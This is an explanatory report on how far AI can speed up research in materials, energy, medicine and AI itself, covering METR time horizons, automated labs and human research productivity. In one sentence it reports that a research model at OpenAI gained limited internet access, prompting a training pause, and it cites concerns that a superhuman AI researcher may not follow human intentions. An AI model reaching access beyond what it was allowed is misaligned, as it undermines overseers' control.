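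Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME, described in *Nature* in 2023, to search for new crystals. In each round, the network picked promising crystals, and researchers checked them with density functional theory and added the results to the training data. By the end, more than 80% of its picks passed the check. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which DeepMind described as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. DeepMind listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable, compared with roughly 48,000 stable crystals known before.

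Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero and don't show how to make them. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time of publication, which suggests that the method often gets stability right. But the stable crystals on the list are only candidates, and "800 years" measures how fast DeepMind could add more of them.

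The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to make predicted materials automatically. AI chose recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray patterns. If a recipe failed, the system proposed another. According to its 2023 paper, the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. The most common problem was that the software had predicted crystals in which two metals alternate in a regular pattern, but the robots had probably made known compounds in which the same metals are mixed at random. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous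 laboratory can do, but accepted that people could analyse the X-ray patterns better.

If the critics are right, the A-Lab made materials quickly but discovered none, so it is not evidence of any speed-up in discovery. The robots worked well, and the main failure was in interpreting the X-ray data, a cognitive task that newer AI may well do better. But Microsoft had a similar problem in 2025, when a critic pointed out that the compound it had made to demonstrate its MatterGen model closely matched one that chemists had described in the 1970s.

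*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted by an MIT doctoral student in late 2024, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. Newspapers and prominent economists cited it widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence" in the data or the research and asked for the paper's withdrawal, so the 44% figure is not reliable evidence of AI's effect on science.

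### A battery electrolyte, from 32 million candidates to one

An electrolyte is the part of a battery that ions move through as it charges and discharges. Most batteries use a flammable liquid, and a solid that conducts ions well would be safer. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory searched for one in 2023. They generated about 32 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. AI models cut these to about half a million that were likely to be stable, then removed those with the wrong electrical properties. Slower physics simulations and checks on cost and availability reduced the list to 18. The computing took about 80 hours.

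Chemists at the laboratory then made one of the most promising materials, a chloride containing lithium and sodium, and used it in a working prototype. Microsoft said the material could cut the lithium in a battery by as much as 70%. The whole project took about nine months. Computing took about three days, little more than 1% of that time, so even an infinitely fast computer would have saved only those three days.

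The fairer comparison is with human researchers working directly, who could never have considered 32 million compounds one at a time but wouldn't have needed to. Chemists already knew the pure lithium and pure sodium versions of this compound, and a specialist might well have tried mixing the two. The search probably saved time, but nobody can say whether it saved a month or ten years.

A prototype also needs much more work before it becomes a product. A battery for an electric car has to survive thousands of charges over more than ten years, and the manufacturer has to make millions that are almost identical. Researchers built the first lithium-based rechargeable cells in the 1970s, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. The price of a battery pack then fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2025, mostly while factories were producing variations on known chemistries.

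AI can shorten some battery testing. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute searched 224 fast-charging methods for those that wear out a battery most slowly. Charging and discharging a battery until it fails takes over a month, so they used one model to predict a battery's life from its first 100 cycles and another to choose which method to try next. They found good methods in 16 days, about 30 times faster than the more than 500 days needed to test every method in full. The predictor worked only because researchers had already run many batteries to failure, and it might not work for a new chemistry that fails in a different way.

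### What automated materials laboratories have delivered

The clearest results from automated laboratories are faster experiments and better versions of particular materials. In July 2025 a group at North Carolina State University reported that its system collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems. It let the chemicals flow continuously and measured them every half second instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. The gain came from how the group designed the apparatus, not from more capable AI.

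MIT's CRESt, described in *Nature* in September 2025, combines robots with models that can process papers, images and instructions in plain English. Over three months it examined more than 900 mixtures of elements and ran 3,500 tests to find a catalyst for a type of fuel cell. The best one contained eight elements and produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar of catalyst as pure palladium. People would have struggled to search mixtures of eight elements by hand. But that type of fuel cell is still a niche technology, and a cheaper catalyst lowers the cost of only one part.

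Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain during 2026, with superconductors among its targets. So far, no material that an automated laboratory discovered seems to have reached large-scale production. That isn't surprising after so few years, given how long lithium batteries and superconducting tape took. All of these projects also face the general obstacles to automating laboratories, such as cost and the variety of equipment.

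### Solar power became cheap mainly through production

Solar power is the best recent example of an energy technology becoming cheap. Engineers at Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, which turned 6% of sunlight into electricity. Good commercial panels now convert about 23%. The price of panels fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, or by a factor of almost 280. Making panels four times as efficient would only have cut the price per watt by a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 70 came from making panels more cheaply.

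On average, the price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total installed capacity. Governments started much of this growth. Japan and Germany subsidised buyers, and China helped manufacturers build large factories.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied the fall in solar prices between 1980 and 2012 and found that research, public and private, was the most important cause overall, though larger factories mattered almost as much after 2001. No single discovery made solar power cheap. Much of the research was about thinner wafers, less waste and better production lines, and companies paid for it because they had a growing market to sell to.

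If each doubling of installed solar capacity cuts the price of panels by 20%, a new kind of cell that halved the price would match the effect of about three doublings. Capacity has recently doubled about every three years, so the discovery would bring cheaper panels around nine years sooner. This is the optimistic case, because a new material starts out in small, expensive factories while silicon keeps getting cheaper. Cells made from perovskites, crystals that absorb light very well, went from an efficiency of under 4% in 2009 to over 25% in little more than a decade, yet they still have a tiny share of the market. Their main weakness is that they wear out too soon for buyers, who expect panels to last 25 years or more outdoors. AI could help to find a tougher perovskite and predict how it will age, but banks may want years of outdoor test results before they finance a solar farm that uses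 it.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest government test of AI in this area is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy runs the mission and wants to connect its supercomputers, experimental facilities and data into one system. The mission's more specific goals include commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s (Axios, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

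Doubling productivity is a modest target compared with what AI companies promise. If the rate of progress rose steadily to twice today's level over ten years, researchers would produce about 14 years' worth of results in that decade. The fusion target is harder to use as a test, because CFS planned to open its first plant in the early 2030s before Genesis existed. If that plant opens on time, the mission will have met its goal even if it sped nothing up.

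Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects after the first year. Twelve larger awards in October, worth $159 million in total, include a digital twin of SPARC, a system for managing geothermal reservoirs and another for designing molecules that extract rare-earth elements. The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but in most of them scientists seem to be using specialised AI models, which is the tool-assisted route.

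Few results are available so far, and the best-publicised one isn't about energy. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a test vehicle called Aires Tide as the "first tangible demonstration" of Genesis. It said it had developed the vehicle seven times as fast as traditional manufacturing would allow, at a fifteenth of the cost, and had dropped it successfully from 32,000 feet in two tests. The project also relied on 3D printing and two of the agency's largest supercomputers, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed. Faster design helps a team that can print a part in days more than one that waits months for a factory, as teams in much of energy research do.

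The Genesis Mission's $5 billion budget (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*) could instead fund other work, and it is not much more than CFS has raised to build SPARC and prepare for ARC. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has denied reports that his office is diverting money to it from other research. If the reports are right, any speed-up from Genesis has to make up for the experiments that lost their funding. Gil also told Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Congress needs to appropriate more for scientific research and development if his efforts are to last.

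## How hard it is to build AI that can carry out research

Most AI used in medicine and energy research today does one step of a project that people run. AI that carries out research would have to run the project itself, including choosing what to try next, detecting when something has gone wrong and judging when the answer is good enough. AI companies have come closest to building such systems for AI research, so most of the evidence is about that field.

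OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

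### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can handle. It pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

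Here t is the time the task takes a person, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the length of task at which the AI should succeed half the time.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task AI can do, not how long AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. They resemble what a new employee could do in the time, rather than what someone who knows the project well could.

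*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

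The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure between 12 and 62 hours.

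Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't affect the recent growth much.

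These numbers have been hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The 27-hour figure from November is close to the original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

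Whole research projects take far longer than 27 hours. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' hypothetical 36-month biomedical project, the cognitive work alone takes 24 months, or about 3,800 hours for one person. The 27-hour horizon would have to double about seven times to reach 3,800 hours. That would happen around the start of 2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or around the start of 2031 if it doubles every seven months. AI would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. But people rarely do 3,800 hours of research as one unbroken task, and an AI that can do each part reliably might need a much shorter horizon.

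### Ordinary work is harder than the tests

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do their own researchers' work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

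A success rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. If the horizon on ordinary work also grew tenfold a year, it would trail the horizon on tests by about a year, which wouldn't change the outlook much.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing much more slowly than estimates based on METR's tests suggest. By his figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The METR-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew far less between June and October 2026 than those estimates would predict.

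The 80% standard may make AI look worse than it is. If a fifth of the requests people make at work are impossible or too vague, no AI could meet that standard, however capable. The 50% figures are therefore a fairer comparison, but Naam's point about growth still matters. A few months of data from two companies aren't enough to confirm or refute it, and slower progress on ordinary work would add years to the time needed to build AI that can carry out research.

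### How much AI already speeds up AI research

How long it takes to build a capable AI researcher depends partly on how much today's AI helps. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

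METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it.

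METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

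Whether the acceleration continues depends on bottlenecks, as it does in other sciences. More ideas are of limited use to an AI laboratory without the computing power to test them. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the analysis behind it.

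If the pace of AI development really did double, AI that had been six years from being capable enough for some project would be three years away instead. Researchers in medicine or energy could start using AI sooner, but their research wouldn't necessarily go twice as fast.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Research also takes judgement about what is worth trying, which researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

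The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. It then compared how much computing the AI and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The efficiency gain resembles the one in Agrawal and colleagues' model, where better choices reduce the number of tests researchers have to run.

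The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the best of about three experts on a problem may be much weaker than the best in the world. The speed of improvement also depends on the measure. The efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months. Both can be true if the last few points on a problem take a great deal of computing, because a slightly better score would then correspond to a large gain in efficiency.

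TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can find a good one, and the evidence on that is less favourable. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and tested whether they could tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. The best model matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher.

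METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The weakness may matter less than it seems for curing a disease, because people can supply the overall question. But a long project keeps raising new questions, and somebody has to decide which to pursue.

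### From software to the wet laboratory

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether AI can choose the next experiment in a wet laboratory, one that handles liquids, cells and chemicals. They built 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics, gave each AI all the information the laboratory had at the time, and asked it to commit to a next step. They then compared its answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task.

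Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the experts in TasteVal, met only 40.5% of the criteria, and GPT-6 Astra met 40.8%. The scores may be somewhat harsh, since a laboratory's own decision isn't always the best one and an AI could lose marks for proposing a different good experiment. The models interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, which suggests that better training could close part of the gap.

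Training AI to do laboratory research is harder than training it to write software. Developers improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which takes many attempts. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts, run 100 at a time. If a computer can run and check each attempt in five minutes, training takes about eight hours. If each attempt is a one-week experiment with cells, training takes almost two years, and the laboratory has to pay for 10,000 experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

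Missing context is another problem. A software agent can read all of the code it is working on, but a biologist knows things that often nobody has written down, such as which batch of cells has been growing oddly or which instrument gives high readings in warm weather. Even in software, the models METR tested do worse on messy tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that AI time horizons in work outside software, including self-driving and computer use, grew at similar exponential rates from very different starting points. If that pattern extends to laboratory decisions, AI could be some years behind its level in software and still catch up quickly. But nobody has yet measured a time horizon for laboratory research over enough years to know.

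### What laboratory robots can do

AI that plans experiments well still needs people or machines to run them. In a typical automated laboratory, experiments take place in plastic plates with dozens or hundreds of small wells. Robotic arms carry the plates between machines that dispense liquids, heat or cool them, and measure the result. This setup suits experiments that fit in a well and that researchers want to repeat with thousands of small changes.

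In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the largest demonstrations so far, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the best one cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the previous record. Someone preparing 100 mixtures a day by hand would have needed more than 360 working days to test as many.

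The task suited robots unusually well because the process uses the contents of cells, so the team didn't have to keep cells alive, and each reaction takes hours rather than weeks. People still prepared the chemicals and improved the procedures. The team also tested only one protein, so the recipe may save less on other proteins.

In another project, from December 2025, GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria. People at the start-up Red Queen Bio carried out the experiments, and the best combination made the method 79 times as efficient. When the company had a robot do one of the steps, it reproduced the relative improvements, but its absolute yields were about a tenth of those people achieved. In materials science, the best results are still the faster data collection at North Carolina State University and the fuel-cell catalyst from MIT's CRESt.

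These results all involve faster testing or better versions of something known, and none is a new medicine. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can do only a limited range of experiments, "mostly some chemistry experiments". Animal work is much harder to automate because a technician has to handle a frightened mouse, inject it in the right place and notice if it looks ill, and each mouse is different. Patient tissue is also difficult because samples vary in size and texture and are often too scarce to risk on a robot's mistakes. Unlike software, robots that handle real materials can also cause spills and fires.

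Zou adds that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, announced a $40 million remotely operated laboratory in 2021. Spread over ten years, that is $4 million a year before staff and chemicals, enough to pay 40 technicians $100,000 each. The technicians would need instruments too, and many research groups can share one laboratory, so the robots may still be cheaper if they run day and night. Robots are a poor investment for experiments that a scientist does only a few times, because programming and testing the robot can take longer than doing the work by hand.

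The gain from laboratory robots doesn't depend on whether a human or an AI plans the experiments. Ginkgo was selling automated experiments before large language models could design them. AI makes automated laboratories more useful by turning plain-English descriptions into instructions for the machines and by choosing the next round of experiments overnight, but it doesn't make cells divide faster.

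### When AI might do research by itself

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than give it up and employ the best human team in the world. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

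Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolate several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do and employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. Most of these trends point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on data from the same company and some on employees' impressions. Under the group's own model, an acceleration as large as METR's estimate also had less than a 4% chance. The group then keeps only the versions of the model that match the estimate, which is reasonable if METR is right. If the true figure is nearer the low end of METR's range, the group's dates are too early.

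Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view.

Mathematics is a good guide to AI development in one respect, because a computer can measure a new model's performance within hours or days. It is a weaker guide to "every field", because biology, for example, has no equivalent of a program that checks proofs, and an AI biologist would have to learn from far fewer results. Patel's first date is therefore more convincing than his second.

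Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast in November 2026, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until it beats every human expert, would happen before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that AI progress depends on computing power and data as much as on researchers' ideas, so a large supply of automated researchers would soon run short of both. He also pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as handling objects, are often the hardest for machines.

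Progress since then has weakened the first argument, at least for now, because METR found acceleration without an obvious bottleneck. The second argument has held up better, as laboratory robots show. If Erdil counts physical work as part of full automation, he and Patel also disagree less than the dates suggest, because AI could match the best experts at everything they do on a computer by 2030 and still need people for physical work in 2040.

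AI seems likely to be able to do most of the cognitive work of AI research within a few years. It will probably be able to plan laboratory research somewhat later, and to do most of the physical work later still. About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expect AI to run whole projects by 2030, which is consistent with this order if people or existing robots still do the experiments.

### Computing, checking and safety

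Using AI heavily is expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Over 220 working days, that is about $5 million, enough to pay 50 scientists $100,000 each. These are the heaviest users, and AI can be far cheaper than people at a particular task, as in TasteVal. But researchers who can get an experiment designed for a thirtieth of the price may well order more than 30 times as many designs, and so spend more in total.

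People also have to check the results. In OpenAI's study of academic scientists, Liao and colleagues found that the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required greater expertise. Checking limits the speedup, however fast the AI is. If it takes a quarter of the time the work used to take, and people have to check everything, they can work at most four times as fast. Developers can raise the limit by having other AI systems do the checking, but then people have to know when to trust those systems.

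Making the most capable systems safe also takes time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and stopped only part of the company's work, so the time lost was small compared with the time saved by a doubling of the pace.

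Later delays could be much longer. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow human intentions. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A five-year agreement would probably delay AI that can run research by up to five years, but specialised AI models and direct work by human researchers could continue.

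Some precautions would also make AI less useful in a laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before its own staff can use it. An AI can prove theorems under those conditions, but to run a laboratory it has to send instructions to machines and order chemicals, some of them dangerous. Developers can guard those connections closely or have a person approve each order, but waiting for approvals reduces the time that automation saves.

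## How hard it is to speed up human research directly

Funders could expand human research immediately, without new technology, because the scientists, laboratories and grant agencies already exist. But governments and companies have been expanding it for decades, and each extra scientist seems to add less than the last. In the Google DeepMind essay *A new golden age of discovery*, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write that the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, while the progress one would expect from that growth has slowed.

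### Progress per researcher

Economists define research productivity as progress divided by research effort:

research productivity = rate of progress / number of researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much each researcher contributes to growth in several industries and products. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the number also reflects spending on equipment. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, 35% a year, was the same in 2014 as in 1971, but the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, a fall of about 7% a year.

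Crops show the same pattern. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, average yields in the United States grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on improving them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Nintil, a research blog, mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found similar declines in research productivity outside the United States.

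These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so if progress instead means transistors added per year, each researcher became over 100,000 times as productive. Percentages make sense for chips, where the five-hundredth extra transistor mattered more than the five-billionth, but less sense in medicine, because an extra year of life is worth as much to a patient at 80 as it was to a patient at 60 when most people died at that age.

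Critics also doubt that ideas have become scarce. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years and found that patents per dollar of research have not fallen. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by about 50% after 1977, and its "breakthrough" patents, the ones that later inventions build on, tripled. But firms' growth, after allowing for patents, fell. In Asterisk's example, if plant breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate even though the research went well.

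Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, because US courts became friendlier to patent holders in the 1980s and firms learned to file more of them. The dispute isn't settled, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that other researchers have criticised the alternative explanations too. If Fort and colleagues are right, though, hiring more scientists would do little in fields that already have good inventions without buyers, and money would do more at the stages after invention.

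### Doubling the rate by hiring

Suppose a government wants chips to improve by 70% a year instead of 35%, and Bloom and colleagues' trend continues. It would immediately need twice as many researchers. They would also reach harder problems twice as soon, so their productivity would fall by about 14% a year instead of 7%, and the workforce would have to grow faster to compensate. After ten years, the government would need about eight times today's number of researchers, compared with twice today's number at the normal pace.

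If no work is duplicated, the fast programme uses the same total number of researcher-years to get in ten years to where the normal one would be in twenty. Falling productivity means further progress takes more researcher-years, but the increase is the same on either schedule. If some of the new researchers repeat each other's work, so that doubling the pace takes 2.5 times as many people, the fast programme needs 25% more researcher-years in total.

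### Eroom's law

New drugs are easier to count than ideas. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" backwards. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number had fallen about a hundredfold by 2010. US approvals had stayed at around 20 to 30 a year, while spending per drug rose sharply. Over the same period, chemists and biologists were getting far better and cheaper tools, including computer-aided drug design.

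The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have roughly doubled since. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. But half of the 46 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Research hasn't become cheaper either. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost at more than $3.5 billion per new drug and concludes that there has been no lasting recovery yet, mainly because so many drugs fail in late trials. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the average cost of a late-stage drug at large companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about 50% after inflation.

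One of Scannell's two main explanations is past success. When a drug's patent expires, it becomes much cheaper but works just as well, and generics now fill over 90% of US prescriptions. A new antidepressant has to be better than several cheap ones, so companies move to diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. To that extent, Eroom's law is a result of having solved the easy problems, which is good for patients.

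The other explanation is that the laboratory models for the remaining diseases are poor. Researchers choose drugs by testing them in cells and animals, so they need models whose results predict what will happen in patients. Tests in infected animals predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, but animal models of Alzheimer's and many cancers predict badly. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

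Funding better disease models is a more promising option than hiring more chemists. Companies have little reason to pay for these models, because once one has led to a drug that works in early trials, competitors can pursue the same mechanism for free. Public money could pay for them instead. Better models would also help AI research, because, as Scannell points out in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, AI trained on data from bad models produces wrong answers faster.

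### Three large programmes

Averages over a whole industry may hide what a concentrated effort can do. The United States has led several, with very different results.

| Programme | Duration | Public spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 1990 to 2003 | About $3 billion | Read about 92% of human DNA, two years ahead of schedule |
| National cancer programme | Since 1971 | More than $150 billion at the National Cancer Institute alone | Death rate about a third below its 1991 peak |
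| Operation Warp Speed | From May 2020 | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 | Two vaccines authorised within seven months |

The Human Genome Project had a measurable goal, the number of DNA letters read, and a working method, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. The teams spent most of the first decade making maps and improving the machines, then went from about 10% of the sequence to a draft covering 90% in roughly 15 months. Competition from Celera, a private company that entered in 1998, probably made the teams work faster. The project's leaders had also promised new treatments, but those took much longer because knowing a gene's sequence doesn't reveal what the gene does or how to correct it.

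Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to develop and produce Covid vaccines. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteers in March 2020, nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorised it in December. The previous fastest vaccine to develop, for mumps, took about four years. Government money helped because it paid companies to build production lines and make doses before anybody knew which vaccines would work, accepting that some doses would be wasted. Deloitte also credits flexible regulators and trial plans agreed in advance, and adds that the industry returned to its old pace after the emergency.

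The biology was unusually favourable too. Researchers already knew from earlier work on related viruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Others had spent about 30 years learning to use mRNA, the molecule that carries the instructions in Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines. The trials were quick because the virus was so widespread. Moderna could announce its first result after 95 of its 30,000 volunteers had fallen ill, which took less than four months. The same trial could have taken years with a rarer infection.

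President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, and the five-year survival rate has risen from about 50% in the mid-1970s to about 70%. Less smoking and earlier detection account for much of this improvement, so only part of it is due to the research.

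In 1971 nobody knew of a single mutation that causes human cancer. Cancer also turned out to be hundreds of diseases, and showing that a treatment prolongs life often takes years. When researchers did know the cause, they could move quickly. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes swap pieces and create one abnormal protein. Scientists first noticed one of the resulting chromosomes in 1960. Chemists later designed imatinib, sold as Gleevec, to block the protein, and doctors could see within weeks whether patients' blood was returning to normal. The drug took less than three years from its first patient to approval in 2001. Survival among patients who respond to it now resembles that of the general population, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

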